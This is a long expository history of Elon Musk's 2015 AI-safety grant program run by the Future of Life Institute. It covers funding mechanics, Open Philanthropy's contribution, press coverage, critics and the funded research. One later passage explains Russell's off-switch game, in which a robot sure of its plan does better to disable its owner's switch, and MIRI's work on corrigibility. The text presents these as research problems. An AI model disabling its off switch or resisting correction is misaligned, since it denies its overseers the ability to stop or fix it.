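The first year's budget is fully committed, so the panel cannot add another project that starts with the others. The one-year projects then end, leaving $0.5 million in each of the second and third years. The panel has awarded $5 million and cannot award the last $1 million in this round, however many good proposals it has turned down.

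The loss depends on how short the projects are. Let *a* be the cost of all the one-year projects and *b* the yearly cost of all the two-year projects, in millions of dollars. If the first year is full, the panel can award

total = 6 − 2*a* − *b*

Every dollar that goes to a one-year project therefore leaves two dollars unspent in later years, and a two-year project that costs a dollar a year leaves one. The panel could award the full $6 million only if every project it funded ran for three years. The institute could presumably have kept the leftover money for a later competition, but that would have done little for the 2015 applicants.

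The institute could avoid leaving money unspent by spreading a project over more years. A team that wanted $300,000 for one year could instead take $100,000 a year for three years. The longer schedule would work well for a graduate student's thesis, for example, but badly for a postdoctoral researcher's one-year contract.

The rule also affected the three-year winners. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that the institute issued its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants because of how its own funding worked. This made it harder for grantees to plan their research and hiring, and to get their universities to approve the plans. Open Philanthropy considered this a minor problem.

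### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start. In March 2015 it named the risks of AI as one of its priorities, and it saw the institute's call as the first attempt to pay mainstream academics to work on them. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with the help of Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that with $6 million the panel would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to give at least $1 million. After the panel met in late June, it settled on $1,186,000 because that would fund every proposal the panel had ranked among the strongest. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the award to August.

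Musk's yearly limit did not apply to Open Philanthropy's money, so the institute could use it for the short projects. In the example above, Open Philanthropy would pay the $0.5 million for the one-year projects. The institute could then spend all of Musk's $2 million a year on three-year projects and have $686,000 of Open Philanthropy's money left for other work. The round would grow from $5 million to $7,186,000, so a contribution of $1,186,000 would add almost $2.2 million in grants, provided that the panel had enough good three-year proposals.

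The actual figures were less neat because Lempel also rearranged budgets to fit the rule. Many applicants who had asked for one or two years of funding agreed to spread the money over a longer period. The staff later estimated that about ten projects would have lost some of their value without these changes.

Open Philanthropy also contributed because it worried that talented researchers would give up on AI safety if their good proposals failed, and because it hoped that a funder would have some say in how the institute ran the competition. It got some say when Amodei joined the review panel and argued for eleven proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. By 2017 Open Philanthropy's staff thought that about eight of the 37 winners had been below the cutoff when it decided to help, though the panel might have funded some of these anyway by giving less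 to others.

The two organizations did not always work together easily. The institute wanted both advice on the proposals and money from Open Philanthropy, which gave it a reason to make the proposals sound good. GiveWell wrote that there were "significantly fewer very strong proposals" in the first round than the institute's polling of its reviewers had implied. GiveWell thought that fewer short deadlines and more advance planning might have made communication smoother. It considered the institute's reliance on volunteers somewhat risky, noting, for example, that no public relations professional had worked on the grants. It admitted that a misunderstanding over the press release was Open Philanthropy's mistake. In 2017 Lempel still thought the grant had been worth the money, but he was less sure it had been worth the time he spent on it.

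Open Philanthropy wanted to influence the process, so its staff wrote down how it worked. They had reason to present their own part as useful, and the institute reviewed both write-ups before publication. But the 2015 account includes criticism that neither side needed to publish, which makes its description of Musk's terms easier to believe.

### How much Musk paid

The institute's tax returns, which ProPublica collects, list its total contributions for each year without separating out Musk's. The last column of the table comes from Open Philanthropy's published list of grants, which gives the year of each award.

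| Year | Contributions to the institute | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,106,459 | $1,186,000 |
| 2016 | $3,290,120 | none listed |
| 2017 | $2,304,798 | $100,000 |
| 2018 | $2,719,565 | $250,000 |
| 2019 | $2,382,596 | $100,000 |
| 2020 | $481,825 | $176,000 |

From 2015 to 2019 the institute took in between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year, and in 2020 contributions fell by four-fifths. This looks like a large donor paying in installments and then stopping. The institute had only $583,196 in total assets at the end of 2015, so Musk did not give it $10 million at once.

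The installments may not have come directly from Musk, however. According to the call for proposals, the grants would go through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large public charity in California. A donor to such a fund gives up the money permanently and usually gets the tax deduction at once, while the charity holds the money until an adviser recommends grants. Here the institute would recommend the grants, and the community foundation would pay the universities. Musk could therefore have put the entire $10 million into the fund in January 2015 without any of it appearing on the institute's tax return, and the fund could have released it at $2 million a year.

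Some money evidently bypassed the institute's books in the first year. The Future of Life Institute reported spending $2.9 million in its 2015 annual report, with 89 percent, or about $2.6 million, going to AI research grants. Its tax return listed total expenses of only $1,704,686. At least $0.9 million of the research grants must therefore have come from somewhere else, most likely the donor-advised fund, whose managers the institute thanked in the annual report.

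The two sets of figures nearly agree for 2016. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists spending of $2.6 million, against $2.7 million on the tax return, and donations of $3.3 million, the same as on the return. By then the grants were probably passing through the institute's own accounts. The 2016 report does not thank the community foundation, but it thanks Musk for a donation that "enabled the continuation" of the grants program, which is the best evidence that his money kept coming after the first year.

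The contributions for 2015 to 2019, which total about $12.8 million, allow a rough estimate of how much of the gift was paid. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants of $1.6 million leaves $11.2 million. In 2020, when the large payments seem to have stopped, donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $306,000. If they gave the same amount in each of the five earlier years, that accounts for another $1.5 million and leaves about $9.6 million, which is close enough to $10 million to make full payment plausible. But the estimate would be much too high if another donor made one or two large gifts in those years, and too low if the donor-advised fund went on paying some universities directly.

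The first round allows a firmer estimate of Musk's share. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, put the planned awards at about $7 million, all of it from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The 37 grants on the institute's list total $6,704,830, less than the $7.1 million it usually quotes, perhaps because budgets changed or because the higher figure includes other costs. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 leaves about $5.5 million from Musk. This assumes that every project received its later payments, which the institute made conditional on success.

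Other sources do not settle what happened to the rest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial Intelligence Programs and Research* lists Musk as giving $10 million in 2015, which is the amount and year of the pledge. The Future of Life Institute's current *Finances* page credits him with "seed funding" for the grants program but gives no amount. The Musk Foundation gave $37.8 million to a donor-advised fund in 2016, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles donors and nonprofits, but that fund belonged to a different provider, Vanguard, and nothing connects the money to the institute. Musk may also have paid the pledge personally, in which case the foundation's returns would not show it. He probably paid the full $10 million, but this is unproven. Musk, the institute or the community foundation could settle the question by publishing the dates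 and amounts of his payments.

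## Press coverage and the standing of AI safety research, 2014 to 2017

Musk's warnings about AI were already international news in August 2014. Reporters returned to the subject when he announced the gift in January 2015 and again when the institute chose its first grantees that July. Musk brought attention to AI safety research, but there is much less evidence for the common claim that his fame made scientists and funding agencies respect it.

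### Three rounds of coverage

The August articles were mostly short reports of Musk's opinion. Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, told ABC News readers that Musk feared AI more than nuclear war. She described Bostrom's book in one sentence and quoted only Musk. ABC News Radio (2014) carried the same story. In it, Newcomb admitted that all this sounded like a science fiction novel but added that "when Elon Musk talks about the future, the world listens". The story ended with Musk's praise for the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*.

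Other reporters gave Bostrom more room, with mixed results. Pasick compared Musk to the comic-book hero Tony Stark and called AI his "new villain", but also explained some of Bostrom's reasoning. The British site of International Business Times wrote that *Superintelligence* "involves a robot uprising", though the book's argument is about software with the wrong goal. Business Insider described the research centers at Oxford and Cambridge and repeated Bostrom's answer when someone asked whether new technology should scare people: "Yes," he said, "but scared about the right things." *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), a notice posted by CSER, the Cambridge center, pointed out that the press had named both centers. Musk had not yet given money to the institute or its cause, so the publicity came from his fame alone.

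In January 2015 the institute sent reporters an announcement, and some of them used it almost unchanged. The car site Jalopnik reprinted much of it under the headline *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You* (2015) and added a joke about a robot beating the reader to death. A Southern California business newsletter ran *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015). The technology site Engadget ran *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet*, a reference to the military computer network in the *Terminator* films. The Christian Science Monitor's headline mentioned a "robot uprising", while Space Daily's more sober one described a gift to keep AI "human friendly".

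Galef listed eight of the outlets that had covered the gift, including TechCrunch, Wired and Mashable. The Monitor was the only general newspaper among them. Most early readers of the coverage were therefore people who already read about technology.

The July coverage had more to report because the institute could now name 37 projects. Vanian (2015), in *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*, described two of them for Fortune. One team wanted to work out who is responsible when a machine causes harm, such as who gets the ticket if a robot runs a red light. Another wanted computers to explain their decisions to people. Vanian imagined a stock-trading program that owed its excellent returns partly to illegal trades, which its owners might discover by asking it for its reasons. He also quoted Dewey, by then the institute's program officer for the grants, who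 compared most AI researchers to engineers who make a nuclear reactor more efficient, and safety researchers to engineers who make sure it does not blow up.

Vanian mistakenly credited the whole $7 million to Musk's $10 million gift, although his own article named Open Philanthropy as a partner.

A BBC article, which the Oxford Martin School also posted, appeared on the same day as *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* (2015). It quoted Musk, Bostrom and Tegmark and mentioned studies of how to build human values into AI. *Future of Life Institute awards $7M to explore artificial intelligence risks* (2015), on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's news site, did not name Musk in its headline but had his photograph above the text.

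The table compares eight of these articles.

| Date | Article | Danger in the headline | Who is quoted | Is the research explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Newcomb | Worse than nuclear weapons | Musk | One sentence on Bostrom's book |
| August 2014 | Pasick | Robots worse than nuclear weapons | Musk, Oxford researchers | Yes, Bostrom's argument |
| January 2015 | Engadget | Skynet | Nobody at length | Only the general aim |
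| January 2015 | Jalopnik | Murderous robots | Musk, the institute | Only in the institute's words |
| January 2015 | socalTECH | Killer robot armies | Musk, the institute | Only the general aim |
| July 2015 | Vanian | None, only "safer" AI | Dewey | Yes, with examples |
| July 2015 | BBC article | Evil AI | Bostrom, Tegmark, Musk | Briefly, by listing projects |
| July 2015 | Kurzweil Library | Unspecified risks | Tegmark | Only the fields involved |

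These eight articles are not a random sample and cannot represent the whole press, but the contrast between January and July is easy to explain. In January the institute had not yet opened its competition, so reporters had a billionaire, a sum of money and a cause that many readers knew only from the movies. They could have described the research priorities, which the institute had published three days earlier, but a twelve-page technical document is hard to turn quickly into a short news item. The money improved the coverage indirectly, because by July it had produced projects whose teams could tell reporters what they planned to do.

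### The trouble with Skynet

The film comparisons in headlines were understandable, because Musk had encouraged them himself. He had mentioned *Terminator* on CNBC and HAL 9000 at MIT, and his tweet about the gift was a joke about losing an eye.

In July 2015, the institute tried to steer reporters away from the Terminator films. *Terminator Genisys*, the fifth in the series, opened that week. Tegmark said that he was not worried about its plot coming true, but that it drew attention away from "the real issues posed by future AI". The BBC ran his complaint under a headline about saving the world from "evil AI", and the Kurzweil Library used it as a subheading that named the film. The same article ended by reporting that an industrial robot had killed a 21-year-old technician inside its safety cage that day at a Volkswagen plant in Germany. Volkswagen said that the robot had no technical defect.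 The accident was a matter of factory safety and was unrelated to the grants.

The grants mostly addressed a failure in which a machine does exactly what people told it to do, but the instruction was bad. A cleaning robot told to leave no mess in view, for example, might park itself facing a wall. Researchers can work on that problem without settling whether a machine can hate people. In films, by contrast, a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers, so the remedy is to destroy it or never to build it. A reader who had seen only the headlines could reasonably conclude that Musk was paying for protection against something impossible.

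Headlines about killer robots also conflated the gift with a separate dispute about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported the gift in January while preparing for a public debate on such weapons. The BBC's first example of a funded project was a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, which accounted for about 2 percent of the roughly $7 million in planned awards.

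The universities used Musk's name in their publicity. Oxford's release, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), announced a £1 million grant that came from the institute. The text credited Open Philanthropy before Musk, but the headline mentioned only Musk. The Cambridge center had done much the same in January, when it reported the gift as the work of its own adviser. Their press officers evidently thought his name would attract more readers than it would put off.

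### The critics

Some prominent researchers thought the discussion premature. Andrew Ng had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might be serious problems in hundreds of years, he said, but he did not yet know how to work on them productively. Critics of Musk have repeated the comparison ever since.

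Ng's remark that he saw no path "for the software we write to turn evil" is a good answer to *Terminator* but a weak one to Bostrom, whose argument does not need machines to become evil or conscious. His point about timing is much stronger. Ng thought that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and he cited machine translation as evidence. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. He inferred that people must learn in some other way. Machine translation has since improved so much that the example no longer supports his view, but in 2015 it was a fair reason for doubt. Ng did worry about jobs, because he expected AI to displace workers faster than industrialization had.

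Someone who accepts Ng's timing might still object to the Mars comparison. A colony on Mars would fill up over generations, and its people would see the problem coming. If AI improved as quickly as Bostrom thought possible, its builders might have days or weeks to respond, so research that takes decades would have to be done beforehand. The comparison therefore assumes slow progress, which is what the two sides disagreed about. The interviewer also contrasted Ng with Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Hassabis built AI systems too, so there were engineers on both sides of the dispute.

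In a LessWrong thread called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (short for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter pointed out that Ng had not dismissed the problem, but had said only that he could not see how to make progress on it. According to another commenter, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, thought human-level AI was not near, agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once it was, and favored discussing them without acting yet, partly because the public already overestimated the risk. The commenter was paraphrasing a video, but the summary fits how many AI researchers talked at the time.

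A year later Ng was a little milder. Fortune (2016) reported from a conference in San Francisco that he repeated the line about Mars, but conceded that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about and said he did not object to committees studying the question, as long as he did not have to sit on one. The institute's grants are compatible with that position. Ng said he could not find productive work to do on the problem, and funding people who wanted to look for it was a reasonable response, though he may turn out to be right that there is none.

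The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, objected to the warnings because of their effect on the public. It gave an annual "Luddite Award", named after the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s, for the worst opposition to new technology. ITIF (2015) put "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse at the top of its list of ten nominees and named Musk and Hawking. In January, ITIF (2016) announced that the "alarmists" had won the month-long public vote with 27 percent. The other nominees included states, for limiting automatic license plate readers, and the paper industry, for opposing electronic labels.

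Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, argued that doomsday talk frightens policymakers and voters, who then support less research, and that society loses the productivity and wages that better AI would bring. He said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and conceded that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in AI research, "including research to ensure that AI is safe". He objected to phrases like "summoning the demon", which he thought undid the good that the money did. A supporter of the institute could agree with much of this, and Tegmark complained about *Terminator* out of a similar worry.

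The award drew some mockery. *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016), a commentary from the Boston public radio station WBUR, found it "a tad surprising" that a foundation devoted to innovation would pick a man whose company was learning to reuse rockets. On a blog of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* objected to the idea that all innovation is good. The foundation had been on Musk's side a year earlier, when, as the same post noted, its main award for 2014 went to state governments that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

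These replies defended Musk's record as an inventor and the right to question a technology, but did not address Atkinson's prediction that alarm would reduce support for AI. The available figures do not support that prediction, since optimistic articles about AI continued to outnumber pessimistic ones in the New York Times, and interest in the field was growing quickly.

### How legitimacy was supposed to spread

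A subject has legitimacy when a researcher can work on it without embarrassment and a university or agency will consider funding it. In the usual account, Musk's gift helped AI safety gain legitimacy through press coverage. Established AI researchers signed the open letter, which showed that serious people cared about the subject, and Musk cited them as his reason for giving. Reporters would mostly have ignored a letter about research priorities, but they covered Musk, and their readers learned that AI safety was a respectable subject.

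The beginning of this account is well supported. The institute published the letter three days before the gift, and Tallinn had paid for the conference where it circulated, so Musk's money did not buy the early signatures. It is unknown whether any early signatory knew a large gift was coming. Later signatures are less informative. By January 18, six days after publication, Stop Killer Robots counted over 4,000, close to half of the year's total. Those signatures came in the week when Hawking's name and Musk's money were both in the news. They are evidence that many people had heard about the letter, but not that thousands of AI researchers had changed their minds.

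Musk cited the researchers in support of a view he already held, and the BBC was still quoting his remarks about them in July.

Engadget's coverage suggests that, if anything, the researchers were vouching for Musk. It told readers that he "isn't some outlier" and cited Hawking and the signatories of an open letter on AI as proof. Musk had compared AI to a demon, and he gained credibility from the fact that Google's director of research had signed the letter. It is less obvious what the director gained from Musk. SocalTECH, by contrast, explained the gift mainly through the "demon" remark, which made it look like one man's private worry.

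The last step, from newspaper readers to the opinion of other scientists, is the weakest. News coverage of scientists has little to do with their standing among colleagues, according to Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. They used Google Scholar profiles to identify the 150 most cited academic AI experts in Britain and the 150 in the United States, then counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each of them up to September 2019. They found no statistically significant relation between citations and news mentions. The ten most mentioned scholars in each country had at least 70 percent of the mentions, and more than half of the scholars had none. Ties to industry predicted news mentions far better than citations did. The 16 percent of scholars with such ties had 65 percent of the mentions and 18 percent of the citations.

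The direction of that relation is uncertain, because companies have large press offices but may also prefer to hire academics who are already famous. The study also concerns individual scholars, and a whole field might gain from coverage in ways that one professor does not. Still, it does not support the idea that press coverage leads to respect among academics.

### The letter, the book, Hawking and Gates without the money

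Most of the publicity could have happened without the gift. The letter was already out, and Bostrom's book had appeared in Britain. Musk had recommended the book to his followers about a month before its American release. Hawking, then the best-known living scientist, had voiced his own fears and signed the letter, and reporters and the Luddite Award's organizers grouped him with Musk even though he had made no such gift.

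Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, was also concerned about AI independently of the gift. That spring, Tegmark (2015) reported in *Gates & Musk discuss AI* that Gates had said he shared Musk's concerns. Of people who dismissed them, Gates asked, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" He also called the institute's new research program, which Musk's gift funded, "absolutely fantastic".

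The money got researchers to write proposals for AI safety work by a deadline, which none of these people could have done by talking. About 300 teams applied, so several hundred people, the great majority of whom received no funding, had to think about AI safety carefully enough to write about it. Without Musk's pledge, a computer scientist persuaded by the letter would have had about as much difficulty finding a grant as before.

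Money can also attract researchers who only relabel their existing work. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had grown more concerned about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. A field that becomes respectable partly because it pays well will contain some of these, and an outsider counting applicants or papers cannot easily distinguish them from new safety work.

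### What Open Philanthropy concluded, and what the agencies did

Open Philanthropy made the most direct attempt to judge the grants' effect on the field's standing. Two years after the awards, its staff wrote that the grant competition had, among other benefits, increased "the perceived legitimacy and necessity of AI safety research". They also believed it had led AI researchers in neighboring fields to consider how they might contribute to safety. They used the grantees' 43 papers and 87 workshops as a rough measure of how many researchers had come across the subject, but said they were uncertain how large any of the benefits had been.

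The opinion of Open Philanthropy's staff deserves some weight because they had watched the competition closely, but it should be discounted somewhat because they had helped fund the competition. Dewey, who had run it for the institute, had since become Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI. However, the staff thought their money had added relatively little to these wider effects, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. Their opinion of the effects is an informed impression, and nobody surveyed AI researchers before and after the gift to test it.

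Open Philanthropy also pointed to two government programs. The clearer case is the National Science Foundation's Robust Intelligence program, which sought proposals on "self-monitoring and self-assessing" intelligent systems, systems that can notice when they are going wrong. Russell had urged the foundation to include language similar to that in the institute's call for proposals. According to Open Philanthropy, the program director, Hector Munoz-Avila, had contacted Russell partly because of the open letter. Open Philanthropy's staff did not know whether the grant competition had played any direct part.

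If that account is right, the credit goes mainly to the letter and to Russell, who had been a leading figure in AI for decades before Musk took an interest. The gift may have helped by making the letter more widely known. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell could influence the agencies more than it had expected.

The other program, on "explainable artificial intelligence", came from DARPA. Like the project in Fortune's article, it aimed to get machines to give reasons for their decisions. Open Philanthropy thought the program might be related to the interest and press around the competition, but said it had no specific information about a causal connection. The similar subject matter is weak evidence that one program led to the other, because a military agency has its own reasons to want explanations, such as officers' reluctance to act on recommendations that nobody can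 explain.

The institute had meant its grants for work that the National Science Foundation or DARPA would probably not fund, but within about two years both agencies were sponsoring research close to some of it.

Open Philanthropy's staff also had the impression that popular articles about AI risk had become somewhat more accurate and more sympathetic to people who raised it. They were unsure how big the change was or whether the competition had caused it. The difference between Engadget's coverage in January and Fortune's in July fits their impression, but it could also be explained by the change in subject from a donor to his grantees.

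### Measuring the news

Two research groups measured newspaper coverage of AI. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than 3 million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to the spring of 2016. They extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in total, and paid three people to read each one. The readers rated how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and marked specific hopes and fears it mentioned, such as better health care or humans losing control of AI.

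Articles about AI became much more common from late 2009. In a summary for Hacker Noon, Fast reported that their share of all Times articles was more than four times as large in 2016 as in 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds grew after 2009. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s.

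That last figure is uncertain. There were only 231 mentions of losing control in the entire period, fewer than eight a year on average, so the figure for the 1980s must rest on a handful of paragraphs. Fast and Horvitz also counted a concern when only one of the three readers saw it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express the concern. Requiring two readers to agree would have removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases. A constant error rate would not create a rising trend, though, and Reddit comments showed a similar rise between 2010 and 2015.

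Horvitz, a Microsoft research director, had a stake in the subject. The institute's list of research priorities ended with his concern about losing control of AI, and he had helped lead a 2008–2009 meeting of AI scientists on the field's long-term future. He and Fast note that a front-page story about that meeting and the revival of neural networks both preceded the rise in coverage, but they do not settle on a cause.

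The surge in AI coverage began almost five years before Musk's tweet about Bostrom's book, so the tweet did not start it. He may have added to it, particularly to coverage of the fear of losing control of AI. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 Times article that refers to "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking" who worry about AI. But yearly totals cannot separate his effect from the effects of Hawking, Bostrom's book and progress in the technology. Monthly counts around August 2014 and January 2015 would be better evidence, though even a sharp jump would only show more attention.

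British newspapers offer a more direct measure of Musk's prominence. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analyzed eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Musk was mentioned in 12 percent of the articles, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the findings, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new products, announcements and other company initiatives. Companies provided 33 percent of the sources and academics 17 percent.

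Academic safety researchers were a small part of the public conversation about AI even after the institute's grants had been running for years. Musk was a large part of it, but a mention of him could concern self-driving cars, a public quarrel or a warning about extinction. The study did not cover the same outlets before 2015, so the 12 percent figure cannot show whether the gift made him more prominent in AI news than Tesla alone would have.

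## What the money paid for, 2015 to 2019

On July 1, 2015, the institute named the 37 winners of its competition, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. About half of the applicants who reached the second round won. According to GiveWell, the review panel judged proposals on quality and favored neither mainstream academics nor the existing AI safety groups. GiveWell was not a neutral observer, since one of its advisers, Amodei, sat on the panel.

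Many of the people involved already knew one another. The largest award went to Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge center. Dewey, who helped run the competition, was a research fellow at the institute, and Tallinn had helped found the center. GiveWell disclosed that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and that five had ties to Bostrom's institute, where a GiveWell analyst was a research associate. The field had consisted of two small groups a year earlier, so any reviewer who knew the subject would have known some of the applicants. But the rejected proposals are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the panel's choices against them.

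### How large the first round was

Tegmark (2015) wrote in *And the winners are…*, on the day the winners were announced, that the institute planned to award "about $7M" over three years. The institute's later page on the program gives $6.5 million. The figures differ partly because they measure different things.

| Total | What it probably measures | Left for Musk after Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 |
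|---|---|---|
| $7,186,000 | The most the two donors would provide | $6,000,000 |
| $6,704,830 | The 37 awards as the panel recommended them | $5,518,830 |
| $6.5 million | The institute's later total | About $5.3 million |

The last drop, of about $200,000, could be due to rounding, or some projects may have ended early or cost less than planned. Musk therefore paid for between $5.3 million and $6 million of the round. The figure in the institute's headline, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, combines Musk's whole pledge with Open Philanthropy's grant, including money the institute had not yet awarded.

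The Oxford–Cambridge center received $1.5 million, or 22 percent of the recommended awards. Four grants for conferences and education totaled $448,807. The remaining $4.76 million or so was for 32 research projects, an average of roughly $149,000, near the bottom of the range the institute had advertised.

### Learning what people want

Stuart Russell received $342,727 to work on the problem of badly written goals, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (2016). He thought a robot should learn what people care about by watching them, instead of relying on programmers to write it down.

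An existing technique, inverse reinforcement learning, does part of this. A program watches someone act and works out which goal would make those actions sensible. It normally assumes that the person is doing the task as well as possible. Russell's group modeled the situation as a game between a person who knows what she wants and a robot that does not, in which both score only when she gets it. The researchers proved that the person's best strategy differs from doing the task well. Someone making coffee, for example, might go slowly and point out the cup she likes, because a robot that understands will make the coffee from then on.

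The group then applied the same idea to the off switch. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing her 10 points. If it goes ahead, the plan is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it announces the plan and leaves the switch alone, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, which raises the average to 6 points (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing by letting her decide, and if she might stop it by mistake, it does better to disable the switch.

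The argument works only if the owner can recognize a bad plan and the robot remains unsure of her wishes. As the robot learns more, it has less reason to defer to her, which is dangerous if it has learned the wrong thing.

By September 2016, Russell's project had produced three conference papers and a graduate course for about 20 doctoral students and five undergraduates, who kept meeting every week.

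Owain Evans at Oxford worked on a weakness in this kind of learning. The usual algorithms assume that people choose the best way to get what they want, but people procrastinate, act on impulse and plan badly. Such an algorithm would infer from a smoker's behavior that he does not want to quit. Evans proposed algorithms that allow for these mistakes and planned to compare their inferences with people's own accounts of what they wanted.

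### The other projects

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute won a grant for a team led by Benja Fallenstein to study very capable systems through mathematics and small models. The team compared this work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the equation for rocket flight in 1903, decades before anyone reached space. One of the team's subjects was corrigible agents, systems that do not resist when their programmers try to fix their goals. Russell's off-switch game is a simple case of the same problem.

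They also wanted to study what happens when a system's theory of the world changes and its goal is still defined in the old theory's terms. Suppose engineers tell a system to make diamonds and define a diamond as an arrangement of carbon atoms. If the system later develops a physics in which atoms are not basic objects, it must work out what counts as a diamond in the new theory. Fallenstein's team described much of the project as continuing its "preliminary efforts", so the grant probably added to work already under way.

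Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University stayed closer to ordinary computer science. A program that has learned to tell cars from pedestrians will normally label a kangaroo as one or the other, because it has no other categories. Dietterich wanted programs to detect when something was new, act cautiously and ask a person for help. This would already be useful in a self-driving car.

AI Impacts received $49,310, one of the smaller awards, to research when AI might match human abilities and whether the change would be sudden. It planned to collect historical cases of sudden jumps in technological progress, and to compare how fast the brain and supercomputers move signals around. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and $8,700 from Bostrom's institute would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops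 and the website. The project no longer urgently needed money. Musk's gift made a bigger difference to an organization this small than to a university laboratory.

Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $76,318 to study which tax and subsidy policies would work best throughout the transition to widespread automation. If automation puts many people out of work, those who still have jobs must support them through taxes, and high taxes discourage the effort that produces new technology. For example, in a group of 100 people where each unemployed person gets $20,000 a year, each worker pays about $2,200 a year if 10 people are unemployed and $30,000 if 60 are.

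The $1.5 million center was to bring together computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts to work on policy for advanced AI. The award was nearly twice what Bostrom's institute had spent in 2014, though Cambridge was to share it. The University of Oxford expected the award to make the institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book, and the largest share of his money went to Bostrom, but the panel made the choice, and in 2015 hardly any other group could have proposed such a center.

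Heather Roff received a grant of $136,918, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Heather Roff* (2016). Governments at the United Nations were discussing whether autonomous weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", and Roff studied what that phrase should require. She compiled an international database of weapons that already had some autonomous abilities, and discussed it on the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016) podcast. Such a database is useful in the debate because a ban that defines autonomy loosely might cover weapons that armies have used for years.

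### Open Philanthropy's review

In April 2017, a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published its opinion of them. Dewey thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. The staff thought nine others were promising enough that they might have funded them directly, and that these nine would probably not have happened without the competition. The 13 projects were about a third of the 37, a respectable result for a first competition in a field with few experienced applicants.

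The staff were less enthusiastic about the rest. They thought at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would have gone ahead anyway, and that Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded any of the six. They did not name these projects, so it is unclear whether the Oxford–Cambridge center was among them. Another eight grants went to people or organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The staff thought these recipients were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the competition. Of the eight or so projects that would probably not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's money, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

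Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than the staff expected one graduate student to cost. The low budgets surprised the staff, who planned to find out the reason. The institute had advised finalists to keep their budgets small, which is probably much of the reason. The staff also worried about researchers relabeling existing work, a problem that low budgets may have worsened. A professor who cannot pay even one student from a grant will often have to attach the work to a project that someone else is funding for another purpose.

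The 43 papers and 87 workshops that the institute counted are weak evidence of how much new safety research the grants produced. Russell's list of publications, for instance, includes both the paper on learning people's goals and one on a general method for planning ahead. The planning paper may well belong there, since his project also covered the limits of computers, but a reader cannot tell from the count. The workshop total may include duplicates. Wendell Wallach of Yale received $180,000 for a series of workshops on controlling autonomous machines, and the first, for 25 people in April 2016, also appears on Russell's list. If the institute added up the grantees' lists, it counted that meeting at least twice.

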